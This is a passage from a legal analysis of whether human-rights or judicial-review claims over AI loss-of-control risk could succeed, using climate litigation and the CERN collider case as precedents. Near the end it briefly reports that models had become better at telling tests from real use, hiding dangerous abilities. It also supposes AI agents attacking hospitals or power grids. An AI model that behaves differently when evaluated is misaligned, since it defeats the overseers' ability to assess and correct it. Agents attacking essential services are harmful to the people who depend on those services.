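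In *Plan B. Earth (R on the application of) v The Prime Minister* (2021), Mr Justice Bourne in the High Court refused Plan B permission to apply for judicial review. Britain already had a framework in the Climate Change Act 2008, which he considered an "insuperable problem" for the claim. The Act sets a target for 2050, requires five-year carbon budgets and created an expert committee to advise the government and report on its progress. Plan B had relied heavily on the committee's criticisms, but Bourne thought they showed the Act working as Parliament intended. He added that the court lacked the expertise to choose between rival extracts from a global debate.

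Bourne distinguished *Urgenda* because the Dutch claimants had challenged a weakened target rather than a framework of laws. He left open whether a similar challenge could succeed in England. He also doubted that any of the claimants were victims. Plan B was an organisation, and "a generalised future risk of harm to the global community" did not seem enough to make the individuals victims.

Lord Justice Singh refused Plan B permission to appeal in March 2022. He wrote in the Court of Appeal's *R (Plan B Earth & Ors) v Prime Minister & Ors* (2022) that the adequacy of the 2008 Act was a subject for democratic debate, not the courts. According to Freshfields, Plan B had said it would go to the European Court of Human Rights if permission was refused. That court declared its complaint inadmissible in December 2022.

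Crosland answered Bourne's main point well by arguing that the Act is not an effective framework if a government can comply with it and still leave people in danger. Both judges left that question to politicians. Singh also relied on Strasbourg never having used the Paris Agreement to interpret Articles 2 and 8, a reason that has weakened since *KlimaSeniorinnen*. But human rights claims have not become easy to win. In *Friends of the Earth -v- Secretary of State for Environment* (2024), the High Court dismissed a challenge to the government's plans for adapting to climate change. Two of the claimants were individuals, one of whom had lost his home to coastal erosion.

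### How Friends of the Earth won with the climate statute

Plan B had also argued that the government was breaching the Climate Change Act, though Crosland called this part of his own case "half-hearted". Section 13 requires the minister to prepare policies that, in the minister's view, will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets. Bourne held that nobody could show a breach of this duty just by disagreeing with the policies.

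Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project used the same section more successfully, by focusing on what the minister had known when approving the policies. According to Leventhal (2025), the July 2022 ruling in their first case, *R (Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth & Good Law Project)*, was the first time a court had considered the minister's duties under sections 13 and 14. Mr Justice Holgate found that officials had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, or that the policies they could quantify would achieve only about 95% of the cuts needed for the 2033–2037 budget. The published strategy also left this out, which breached the duty in section 14 to report to Parliament. Holgate ordered a new report but rejected an argument that human rights law required a stricter reading of the Act.

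The government published a revised plan in March 2023, and the three groups sued again. In *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security* (2024), the High Court found the new plan unlawful too. The law firm Linklaters explains that the decision was irrational because the minister had assumed the government would deliver every policy in full, which the evidence did not justify. Alternatively, if the minister had not assumed this, the decision was still unlawful because officials had given too little information about which policies might fall short.

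The groups did not need to be victims, because they were enforcing a statute rather than ECHR rights. But they won less than Urgenda did, because neither judge ordered the government to cut emissions further or adopt a particular policy. Ministers had to redo the plan on better information, and published a third version in October 2025. Anisman, of the law firm Burges Salmon, warns that cases without a specific climate statute may face additional hurdles.

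### Friends of the Irish Environment

The Irish Supreme Court considered a human rights claim and a statutory claim in the same case. Ireland's 2015 climate act set the objective of a low-carbon, climate-resilient economy by 2050 and required the government to adopt a plan specifying how to achieve it. Friends of the Irish Environment, an association, challenged the 2017 plan, under which emissions would initially rise. It argued that the plan breached the act and violated the rights to life and bodily integrity. The High Court dismissed the case in 2019.

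In *Friends of the Irish Environment CLG v. The Government of Ireland* (2020), seven Supreme Court judges unanimously quashed the government's plan for cutting emissions. The government had argued that the plan was a matter of policy, so a court could check only whether ministers had followed the right procedure. Chief Justice Clarke replied that the policy had become law when parliament put it in a statute. Whether the plan complied with the statute was therefore a legal question, although the choice of how to cut emissions might not be.

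The act required the plan to give enough detail for a reasonable and interested member of the public to judge whether it was realistic. The plan had to cover all 33 years to 2050, though it could be less precise about the later years. Clarke found much of it "excessively vague or aspirational". The chapter on agriculture, for example, promised further research into beef genomics.

The association had no standing to argue that the plan violated rights, because a company has no life or body to protect. Irish courts sometimes relax this rule for people who cannot easily sue for themselves, and had done so for the unborn and for prisoners with psychiatric problems. But almost anyone in Ireland could have brought the climate claim. The association's only real explanation for suing in its own name was that it wanted to protect individuals from paying costs if they lost, and Clarke thought it could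 have supported them in other ways. He applied the same reasoning to Articles 2 and 8 ECHR.

IUCN's *The Irish Supreme Court Judgment in Climate Case Ireland* calls the judgment "One Step Forward and Two Steps Back". That seems harsh from the point of view of someone suing over AI risk, because Clarke left room for individuals to sue. He wrote that the court would have had to consider the right to life if people with standing had brought the case. He also mentioned *Crotty* (1987), in which the economist Raymond Crotty stopped the government from ratifying a European treaty without a referendum, even though the treaty affected him no more than any other citizen.

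### Britain's plans for an AI law

The climate groups won in both countries because legislation imposed a duty that a judge could check. The UK Parliament has imposed very few such duties concerning AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did require the government to report on AI and copyright, and ministers did so on 18 March 2026, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). If they had not, a court could probably have ordered them to. No British statute requires a similar report on loss of control over AI.

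The UK government acknowledges the danger. Andy Burnham warned on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, also rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he objected because most development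 happens in the United States and China, and because Britain might lose access to the technology if it acted alone.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses, called the existing law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. More than 70 MPs and peers support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, but the government says this is not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

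### The test claim in London

A British court would almost certainly refuse permission for the test claim as it stands. The claimants want adequate binding rules for private developers, which would need an Act of Parliament, and section 6(6) excludes a failure to propose or pass one. The foundation could not qualify as a victim. The three residents might do slightly better than Plan B's claimants, since the test claim takes the risk as proved, but they would still rely on a danger they share with everybody.

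AI claimants have a better case than Plan B did in one respect. Bourne could point to a detailed climate statute, but AI has no equivalent. The government would have to rely on a mixture of general laws, sector regulators and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but does not license them. This gap helps claimants show that protection is inadequate, but it does not help them get a remedy, because the obvious way to fill it is legislation, which a court cannot order.

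Claimants might argue instead that it is irrational for Burnham to warn of a tipping point and then put off a bill. This argument would fail for the same reason Wheeler's case did. Even if a court were willing to review the decision, a rational minister could hold Reynolds's reasons, whether or not the judge agreed with them.

The residents would do better to ask for measures that need no new Act, such as a national plan for an AI system that escapes human control. They could write to the responsible minister and challenge a refusal under Article 2. This would avoid section 6(6), but they would still have to meet the victim requirement, and a judge could still say that the government has wide discretion over how to prepare. The foundation could challenge the refusal on ordinary grounds, where its standing is secure, but it would need to rely on a statute or a serious flaw in the minister's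 reasoning.

Losing would be expensive. Bourne awarded the government £20,000 in costs at the permission stage alone. The Aarhus Convention limits what losing claimants pay in environmental cases, but it would not cover AI. English courts can cap costs in other public-interest cases, but only after granting permission.

### Decisions a British court could still review

In *Padfield* (1968), a dispute about milk prices, the House of Lords established that a minister must use a discretionary power to promote the purposes of the Act that grants it. Claimants in an AI case could therefore look for an existing power that a minister has refused to use for a reason that conflicts with the Act's purposes.

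The best basis for a claim may be the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed in early December 2026. The bill would extend Britain's cybersecurity rules to data centres and let ministers add requirements later. If AI agents kept attacking essential services and a minister refused to consider new requirements, a court could examine the refusal. But Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with AI, and a judge would not interpret a cybersecurity law as creating a licensing system for frontier models.

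The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, emergency services and some other bodies to assess the risk of emergencies and maintain plans for them. A foundation could challenge a body that had never considered an AI emergency. Such a challenge would resemble the Friends of the Earth cases, because the court would check whether the body had done what the Act requires. However, the duty falls mainly on local bodies, which can do little about a frontier model in California.

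Other decisions can be reviewed but bear less directly on AI risk. Ministers can block takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds. The communications regulator Ofcom enforces online safety law, which deals more with harmful content than with loss of control. An objector can challenge planning permission for a data centre, usually over its environmental effects, but a win would delay only one building. Britain's refusal to join an international declaration would be hard to challenge, since judges leave diplomacy to the government. As of September, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led call for human control of AI, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026).

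Nobody is known to have brought a claim like the test claim in either country, though there have been related cases. In 2020 Ed Bridges won an appeal against South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, but he was challenging something the police did, and the cameras had scanned his own face. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing the company xAI in the High Court over sexualised images made with its chatbot. Campaigners who want an AI bill have written to the prime minister instead of suing, for example in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

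### The test claim in Dublin

The prospects are somewhat better in Ireland, provided the residents bring the claim. The foundation would lack standing to assert their rights, as Friends of the Irish Environment did, but it could pay the lawyers. The residents would rely on the rights to life and bodily integrity in the Irish constitution, which has no equivalent of section 6(6). They could also sue by ordinary High Court action, which does not need leave. The government would argue that the residents face no special danger, and the residents would cite *Crotty* and Clarke's remarks in response. No Irish court has yet decided whether these are enough to establish standing for a claim about a future risk to everyone.

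Ireland is one of more than 20 countries that have joined the Finnish initiative, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. This would help the residents show that the government takes the danger seriously, but an international commitment becomes Irish law only if parliament makes it so.

Claimants could also look for a written duty, as the climate association did. The EU's AI Act requires member states to give their national AI authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources. An Irish court could examine a complaint that the government had not done this, though "adequate" is a much vaguer standard than the climate act's requirement of a specific plan. The complaint would also not address the main concern, frontier models, because the European Commission, not the Irish authorities, enforces the duties for those models.

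If the residents won on constitutional grounds, the court would probably declare that the state had breached its duties rather than order it to act. In *T.D. v. Minister for Education* (2001), the Irish Supreme Court overturned an order requiring the government to build secure units for troubled children on the government's own timetable. The judges held that a court could give such an order only if the state had deliberately disregarded its constitutional duties. It would be hard to accuse a government of that if it admits the danger of AI and says it is working on an international agreement.

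## KlimaSeniorinnen and the European Court of Human Rights

Damien Carême and Plan B took their climate complaints to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after losing in their national courts, but it dismissed them as inadmissible. An association of older Swiss women won the court's first judgment against a state for doing too little about climate change in April 2024, although the judges refused to hear the complaints of four of its members. The court accepted the association's complaint under a new rule for climate cases, and the test claim's prospects in Strasbourg depend largely on whether that rule could cover AI.

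### The Swiss request for a ruling

Swiss courts must apply federal statutes even when they conflict with the constitution, so the women could not ask a judge to strike down the country's climate law. They relied instead on Article 25a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a person ask a federal authority for a formal ruling on a "real act", a broad term for what the authority does, or fails to do, without issuing a decision. The person can then appeal the ruling, much as a French claimant can challenge a minister's refusal. But the act or omission must affect the person's own rights or obligations, and the person must have an "interest worthy of protection".

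The association, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, and four members made their request on 25 November 2016. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the association has more than 2,000 members, women living in Switzerland whose average age is 73. The four individuals were born between 1931 and 1942. One wore a pacemaker and had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in 2015. The group argued that heatwaves harm older women more than other people, to show that they were not suing on behalf of the general public.

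They asked the government, the environment department and two federal offices to prepare legislation cutting emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020 and 50% by 2030. They also asked the authorities to properly carry out the existing law, which required only a 20% cut by 2020. If the authorities refused, the women wanted a ruling that the omissions were unlawful.

The department rejected the request in April 2017, reasoning that the women mainly wanted new general rules and could pursue those through their political rights. In November 2018 the Federal Administrative Court dismissed their appeal because climate change did not affect them differently enough from everyone else. The judges said climate change also harmed infants, city dwellers, foresters and winter tourism. This reasoning makes a claim harder to bring as the danger spreads to more groups, and it would defeat almost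 any suit over loss of control of AI.

The Federal Supreme Court gave another reason in May 2020, holding that the omissions did not yet affect the women's rights with enough intensity, because the world was not expected to exceed the Paris Agreement's limit of "well below 2°C" in the near future and still had some time to prevent this. It too called the case an *actio popularis* and recommended political means. Neither court decided whether the association could sue, since both looked only at the four individuals, and this omission later counted against Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights.

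### Why the association got in and its members did not

The women complained to the court in Strasbourg in November 2020, and a Grand Chamber of 17 judges ruled on 9 April 2024. The judges first considered whether the applicants had victim status. The court normally examines a violation only after it has happened, and accepts a future risk "only in highly exceptional circumstances". In those cases, the applicant needs convincing evidence that the violation will probably affect them personally.

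The judges were concerned that almost anybody in Europe could ask them to change general policy if they accepted everyone whom climate change might harm, but that a government could fail badly without anyone being able to complain if they accepted too few people. They set a threshold for individuals that they called "especially high". An applicant in a climate case must face a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change and must have a pressing need for individual protection, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

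The judges unanimously found that none of the four women qualified as a victim. The court accepted that heatwaves had reduced their quality of life and that older women are particularly vulnerable, but belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. None of them had a critical medical condition that she could not manage with the protective measures available in Switzerland. Carême's complaint, decided the same day, failed because he had moved away from Grande-Synthe. The court added that almost anyone could have a legitimate reason to feel anxious about the climate, so anxiety could not distinguish a victim from the general public.

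An association cannot be a victim of this kind of harm. But the court, by sixteen votes to one, allowed associations to represent affected people in climate cases if they meet three conditions. The association must be lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there. Its statutes must commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country. And it must be genuinely qualified and representative, which the court judges from factors such as its membership, activities, non-profit character and governance. The association does not have to show that anyone it represents would qualify as a victim.

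The court gave several reasons for this, nearly all about climate change. States have recognised in a UN treaty that climate change is "a common concern of humankind". Its worst effects will fall on people with little or no say in today's decisions, and those effects may be irreversible by the time they are felt. Climate cases also need money and expertise that few individuals have. The judges also drew on the Aarhus Convention and on a survey showing that most member states let environmental associations bring climate cases, at least in theory.

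### What Switzerland had done wrong

The court found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had breached Article 8 ECHR. Switzerland had gaps in its climate legislation and had never set a limit on its total emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The judges found it unnecessary to decide whether Article 2 applied. They left the choice of measures to Switzerland, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments.

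The breach of Article 6, which protects access to a court, matters more for procedure. All 17 judges found this breach, including the one who dissented on other points. The finding is narrow, because Article 6 gives nobody a right to make parliament legislate or to have a court override a statute. Most of the women's 2016 request therefore fell outside it. The rest was a complaint that the authorities had not carried out existing Swiss law. This part concerned the right to life and physical integrity, which the Swiss constitution protects, and the Swiss courts should have dealt with it.

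The Swiss courts had not examined the association's standing at all, and the association had no other way under Swiss law to bring its complaint before a judge. The European Court of Human Rights also rejected the Federal Supreme Court's argument that there was still time, because the Swiss judges had not looked closely enough at the scientific evidence. It held that when a future harm is "real and highly probable", the fact that it is not strictly imminent should not by itself keep a case out of court.

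The four individuals also lost on Article 6, because better implementation of the existing law would not have affected any of them directly enough.

### Judge Eicke's objection

Tim Eicke, the British judge, was the only dissenter. He accepted that climate change was urgent but thought the majority had gone well beyond the permissible limits of interpretation by unnecessarily widening the concept of a victim and creating a right that is not in the convention. Governments had repeatedly declined to add a right to a healthy environment to the convention. According to Columbia Law School's *Historic and Unprecedented* (2024), he also thought the rule for associations essentially made the *actio popularis* possible.

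Eicke had practical doubts too. Switzerland's latest report to the UN on its climate policy ran to 297 pages, and 21 experts had reviewed an earlier submission. He did not believe the court could carry out a comparable review. He also warned that states have often replaced the laws at issue by the time the court rules on them, and that litigation may distract governments from acting.

The majority said that elected politicians have the main responsibility for climate policy and that the court gives their choices considerable weight. But when a policy affects someone's convention rights, it is also a matter of law, and the court cannot refuse to consider it. The conditions an association must meet to bring a case were meant to keep out abstract complaints on behalf of the public.

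Síofra O'Leary, who presided over the case and has since left the court, has defended this answer. O'Leary (2026) concedes in *Courts and Climate Change* that the hardest problem was how to admit an association when none of the four members had qualified to complain individually. She replies that a complaint about a danger to everyone is not an *actio popularis* if it concerns people whom the danger actually affects. She cites a scholar who describes such people as having "second-degree victim status". They are a smaller group than the public but a larger one than those who could complain individually.

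This works quite well for women in their seventies and eighties during heatwaves. It is less convincing for an association that speaks for everybody in a country, though the court has since admitted associations of roughly that kind. Eicke's practical doubts would carry more weight in an AI case, where judges would have no agreed figures and the models might be obsolete before the hearing. KlimaSeniorinnen took more than seven years from first letter to judgment.

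### Duarte Agostinho: sue at home first, and only your own state

On the same day, the court refused to hear a more ambitious climate case. Six young people from Portugal had complained that Portugal and 32 other countries were contributing to the heat and wildfires that threatened them. They had not first sued in any of those countries.

The court held that the applicants should have gone to the Portuguese courts. Portugal's constitution protects the right to a healthy environment, and Portugal is one of the few European countries that allow an *actio popularis*, so they could hardly argue they had no remedy there. Columbia Law School notes that the judges also wanted a national court's views before giving their own.

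The complaint against the other 32 states failed because the applicants were outside their jurisdiction. A state normally owes ECHR duties only to people on its territory or under its control. The court accepted that emissions harm people across borders but refused to extend jurisdiction on that ground, because anyone in the world could then invoke the ECHR against a European state. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child takes a broader view and asks whether the state could reasonably foresee the harm.

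A resident of Belgium could therefore complain in Strasbourg that Belgium was failing to protect them from Google DeepMind's models, but not that Britain was failing to regulate the company, which is based in London. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are, have not joined the ECHR, so nobody can sue them in Strasbourg.

### How far the rule for associations reaches

The court soon had to decide whether associations could represent people in other environmental cases. *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (January 2025) concerned an area near Naples, home to almost three million people, where criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste for decades. Residents and several associations complained that the authorities had known and done too little. The court refused to hear the associations. O'Leary explains that it considered the 2024 rule justified by the "specific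 considerations relating to climate change".

Residents of the officially listed municipalities won under Article 2. They did not have to prove that the waste had caused their own illnesses, because living in the polluted area exposed them to a sufficiently serious risk. The judges also held that scientific uncertainty about the precise health effects did not excuse Italy from acting. AI claimants would like to use both points, but unlike the residents, they have no map showing who is in danger.

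In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (October 2025), two environmental organisations and six young people challenged licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. The individuals, including the indigenous applicants, failed the victim test. The Court admitted the organisations as a collective means of defending people in Norway against climate change, although they were general environmental groups whose members, unlike those of KlimaSeniorinnen, did not share a particular vulnerability.

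They then lost on Article 8. The court looked mainly at whether Norway's decision-making process was sound, and accepted that Norway could assess the emissions from burning the oil later, before allowing production. The ruling helps AI claimants a little, because it suggests that once an association falls under the rule, the judges do not require a narrowly defined membership. It does not extend the rule beyond climate change.

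An association must still show that it qualifies for standing. In *Fliegenschnee v. Austria* (November 2025), an association had not provided enough detail about its members and statutes, so the court left open whether it had standing. Individuals have continued to fail. In July 2025, for example, a panel of three judges rejected a complaint about Germany's revised climate law because the applicants had not shown intense personal exposure. O'Leary, surveying the case law in April 2026, mentions no case in which the court had applied the rule for associations to anything but climate change.

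### The test claim in Switzerland

If the foundation and the three residents were in Switzerland, they could send the responsible federal department a request under Article 25a. The request would list what the department has failed to do about loss of control and ask it to act or to declare the omission unlawful.

The Swiss authorities could argue that they are already preparing legislation, since in February 2025 the government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and ordered a draft law by the end of 2026. A court would probably tell the claimants to take part in that process, as the Federal Supreme Court told the climate claimants in 2020. The authorities could not argue that EU law forbids national rules, as a Dutch or German government might, because the EU's AI Act does not apply to them.

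The residents would also have to show that loss of control affects them differently from other people, which they could not do. The 2024 ruling does not oblige Swiss judges to drop this requirement for AI, but it makes it riskier for them to ignore the foundation or to say there is still time without examining the evidence.

The foundation's best complaint would be that the authorities are not using powers they already have, because Article 6 protected only that part of the climate request. It could, for instance, ask the federal cybersecurity office to plan for AI agents that attack hospitals or power grids. The courts would leave a request for a licensing law to parliament.

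### Using the national courts first

Claimants elsewhere would have to exhaust their options in their national courts before going to Strasbourg. In the Netherlands that would mean taking the tort suit to the Supreme Court, and in Germany it would mean filing a constitutional complaint. In France a challenge to a minister's refusal would end at the Conseil d'État. In Britain claimants would have to apply for permission for judicial review and appeal if the judge refused. They must raise the substance of their ECHR complaint in the national proceedings, and then have four months from the final national decision to apply to Strasbourg.

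The court excuses people from using a remedy that has no reasonable prospect of success, but doubts about the outcome are not enough. AI claimants would be unwise to rely on this exception, since no national court has yet ruled on a claim like theirs. Everyone who might later complain to the court, including the three residents in a Dutch suit, should take part in the national case.

Under this requirement, claimants in the Netherlands, who have a good chance of a hearing at home, might never need Strasbourg. Claimants in Sweden or Britain would probably be refused early and reach Strasbourg sooner, but the judges there would have no national court's findings about AI to work from.

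### Whether the foundation could represent people in Strasbourg

The foundation would have a respectable argument for extending the climate rule, because loss of control might be irreversible, it threatens children who cannot vote, and a case about it would need expensive experts. *Cannavacciuolo* is easier to distinguish than it first appears. The residents near Naples could complain for themselves, so refusing the associations did not leave everyone without a remedy. If no individual can qualify over AI, refusing the foundation would mean that nobody could complain, the outcome the judges wanted to avoid in 2024.

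This argument is unlikely to succeed soon, however. The Aarhus Convention does not cover AI. The judges in the 2024 ruling also relied on years of national courts hearing climate associations, and AI has no such record. In a later case about toxic waste, the court limited the rule to climate change, even though it had decades of experience with toxic waste. It would need a strong reason to extend the rule to AI, a newer and more disputed danger. The court is most likely to change its position if a few national courts first allow associations to sue over AI risk.

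Outside climate cases, the court has occasionally let an organisation act for someone who could not complain. For example, a Romanian group represented a severely disabled young man with no relatives who had died in a psychiatric hospital. This exception would not help the foundation, because the three residents are alive and able to complain themselves.

Even under the climate rule, a group's statutes should mention defending the human rights of people in the country concerned. The rule lets a group represent "other affected individuals" as well as its members, but the court looks at membership when it decides whether the group is representative. A Dutch or German foundation legally has no members, so it would be safer for it to bring the case with an association that has a few thousand members and can prove it.

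### Whether any resident could be a victim

The test claim assumes that the danger is real but shared by everyone. In the climate ruling, the judges refused to treat everyone at risk as a potential victim, because that category "could cover virtually anybody". They would very probably say the same about AI. The claim would also be difficult under Article 2, because the court's definition of an "imminent" risk includes closeness in time, which makes it stricter than the Dutch Supreme Court's.

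The residents could point out that the court has not always turned applicants away because many other people were affected. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court let a publisher challenge a law on secret phone surveillance without proving that anyone had listened to him, although the law applied to every mobile phone user in the country. In *Bradshaw v. the United Kingdom* (July 2025), three politicians complained that Britain had responded inadequately to Russian interference in elections. The court examined their complaint even though the interference was not aimed only at them, but it found no violation.

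Neither case is close enough to help the residents much. Zakharov challenged a power that the state itself used in secret, and the politicians complained about elections in which they had stood. The residents are worried about what a private company's system may do to them and to everyone else.

A resident would have a better chance after an incident. The court said in 2024 that its strict test does not apply to people who complain about a specific loss they have already suffered. If AI agents disabled a hospital's systems and a patient was injured, the patient could argue that the state had no adequate rules to prevent it. The court might then clarify the state's duty to regulate frontier AI. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home, in a region where such agents have already cut the power, might qualify even before being hurt. The drawback is that both applicants would have to wait for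 a serious incident before suing.

### What Article 6 could add

If a national court refused to examine the claim, the foundation could complain about that refusal, as KlimaSeniorinnen did. This may be its most realistic complaint in Strasbourg, because associations had some success under Article 6 long before the climate cases. In *Gorraiz Lizarraga v. Spain* (2004), the court let an association rely on Article 6 to protect its members' homes and way of life from a planned dam.

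An Article 6 claim about AI risk would still have to meet the conditions that most of the Swiss request failed. The dispute must be about a right that national law at least arguably recognises, and the result must be directly decisive for that right. Article 6 would not help a British claimant overcome the rule that courts cannot order the introduction of a bill, because the Strasbourg court accepts the separation of powers as a legitimate reason for limiting access to a court. It might help a claimant whose case a constitutional court had arbitrarily refused, since Article 6 can apply where national law lets individuals challenge a statute directly.

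Two older Swiss cases show how a government would respond. In 1997 the court held that people living near a nuclear power station could not rely on Article 6, because they had not shown that it exposed them to a serious, specific and imminent danger. In 2000 it rejected a similar complaint, reasoning that the applicants were really contesting the use of nuclear energy, which was a political decision. AI claimants who demanded a halt to frontier development would get the same answer. The 2024 ruling relaxed the imminence requirement, but in the context of climate change.

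The foundation should therefore complain that the state has failed to perform a specific existing duty, and that this failure endangers its members. In an EU country, this could be the duty to fund the national AI authorities. Claimants might also use that duty in Dublin, though they would have to explain how the funding protects anyone's life. If the national judge refused to consider the point, the Strasbourg court might find a breach of Article 6.

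A win would oblige the state to provide proper access to a court, but that court could still reject the claim. For example, according to O'Leary, Finland's Supreme Administrative Court accepted in 2025 that environmental associations could challenge the government's failure to take further climate measures, in line with the Strasbourg court's reasoning on access to justice. It then ruled against them because it found the failure was not serious enough to be unlawful.

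## The CERN collider complaint and the proof of a disputed catastrophe

The comparison has so far assumed that loss of control over AI is a proven danger. A government would dispute that first, and it would find respectable experts to support its position. The closest precedent is a German complaint about the CERN collider, which the complainant feared might destroy the Earth. The complaint failed because she could not plausibly explain how this would happen.

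### A complaint about the end of the world

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics organisation, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together in a tunnel near Geneva. Physicists had discussed a theory under which the collisions might create tiny black holes. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, feared that one of them would keep growing by pulling in the matter around it. She complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which refused her complaint. According to the court's order (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010), she thought the planet might have less than five years left.

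CERN has immunity from the courts of its member states, so the complainant sued Germany, one of its 20 members at the time. She wanted the government to press CERN to limit the collider to the energy of older machines until someone empirically refuted the warning. European claimants in an AI case would also be suing their state over something others are building, often abroad.

The administrative court in Cologne refused an interim order in September 2008, and the higher administrative court in Münster rejected the complainant's appeals that November and December. The judges did not consider the danger probable enough, and thought the government had done enough by investigating and assessing the risk.

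She then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, where a chamber of three judges refused her complaint on 18 February 2010. The judges did not require her to finish the main proceedings first, a requirement that stops many complainants, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before those proceedings ended. If she was right, she would then have lost her rights for good. AI claimants who lose an application for an interim order could try the same argument. They would need to name a comparable moment, such as the start of a particular training run, and developers seldom announce those.

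### Why the size of the harm was not enough

The court's general principles favour people who fear a catastrophe. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could have consequences of "apocalyptic" proportions, scientists must be able to practically rule them out. If there is a comprehensible way for such a disaster to happen, and scientists are discussing it or experts cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop doing so.

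The complainant first had to show that a danger existed, and a few isolated warnings were not enough. She also could not simply demand that the state disprove her theory. The few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most physicists considered the scenario impossible. The judges expected her to answer the majority's evidence. For example, cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing harm, and some very dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

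The judges also found that she relied on extra assumptions that nobody had published or worked out, even in outline. Other people must be able to check a complainant's account of cause and effect independently. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a disaster to fit it.

The complainant could not make up for these gaps by pointing out that the whole planet was at stake. People who worry about extreme risks often argue that even a tiny chance of an enormous loss justifies action. The court accepts a version of this argument, but only after the complainant has shown a plausible link between the activity and the harm. The judges contrasted her case with two of the court's earlier rulings on nuclear power, where everyone agreed that radioactivity can kill and the only doubt was whether engineers could contain it.

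This is a sensible way to separate credible warnings from speculation, but it favours dangers that scientists already understand well. The dangers of a new technology are least understood at the beginning, when precautions are often cheapest. The judges partly dealt with this by requiring the authorities to make every effort to recognise possible dangers early, use every available source of knowledge and have experts analyse the risk.

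Even if a complainant had a plausible theory, the court would leave it to the government to weigh competing scientific opinions and would check only whether the government had considered the tenable ones. In the collider case, the government had done so and had concluded that there was no danger.

### The other collider suits

The woman pursued the main proceedings in the administrative courts and lost there too. In October 2012 the court in Münster found no objective reason to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). The main report was a 2008 review in which five physicists, including Ellis and Giudice, examined black holes and several other imagined dangers and found no risk. Four of the five worked at CERN, though outside scientists checked their conclusions.

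Other opponents, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2008. They sued CERN's 20 member countries, and the court refused within three days to order a halt, according to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* also reports the refusal and adds that the court still had to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. No judgment on that question is on public record, so the case shows only that the court would not stop the experiment on the evidence it had.

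A federal court in Hawaii dismissed another suit for lack of jurisdiction. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the lawyer Eric Johnson argued that courts need better methods for such cases, because the usual test for an injunction doesn't work when one side alleges the end of the world. He also doubted that judges could rely on particle physicists as witnesses, since anyone expert enough to testify had a career that depended on the experiments. AI is different because some of the people who would lose most from strict rules are giving the warnings.

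### What Urgenda did not have to prove

In Urgenda, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands recorded that the Dutch state accepted the danger of warming and disputed only what the law required of it. The judges therefore did not have to choose between rival experts on whether warming could kill people.

They also had figures linking the harm to a policy. Avoiding the worst consequences meant keeping warming below 2°C, which required keeping greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below 450 parts per million. The range of 25 to 40% for developed countries followed from that limit. Climate scientists had worked out each step, and governments had endorsed the result.

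The parties had a narrower scientific dispute about the range. The state argued that a later UN climate report described other ways of meeting the 2°C limit, with smaller cuts at first. The appeal judges rejected this because those scenarios relied on technologies they thought unrealistic. They added that the state could not wait for complete certainty that the ordered cut would work, since a high degree of plausibility was enough under the precautionary principle. An AI claimant could quote this, but the judges were applying precaution to a remedy for a danger both parties accepted. In the collider case, the German judges refused to accept precaution as proof of the danger itself.

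### What an AI claimant could file

A person who sued over AI in December 2026 would have far more evidence than the collider complainant did, starting with the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the second edition, which appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report treated loss of control as a serious possibility and noted that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes dangerous abilities harder to find. But it also concluded that the systems of the time could not yet cause such a disaster, and that experts disagreed widely about its likelihood. The government would quote those conclusions, and the claimant would reply that they predate the events of the summer.

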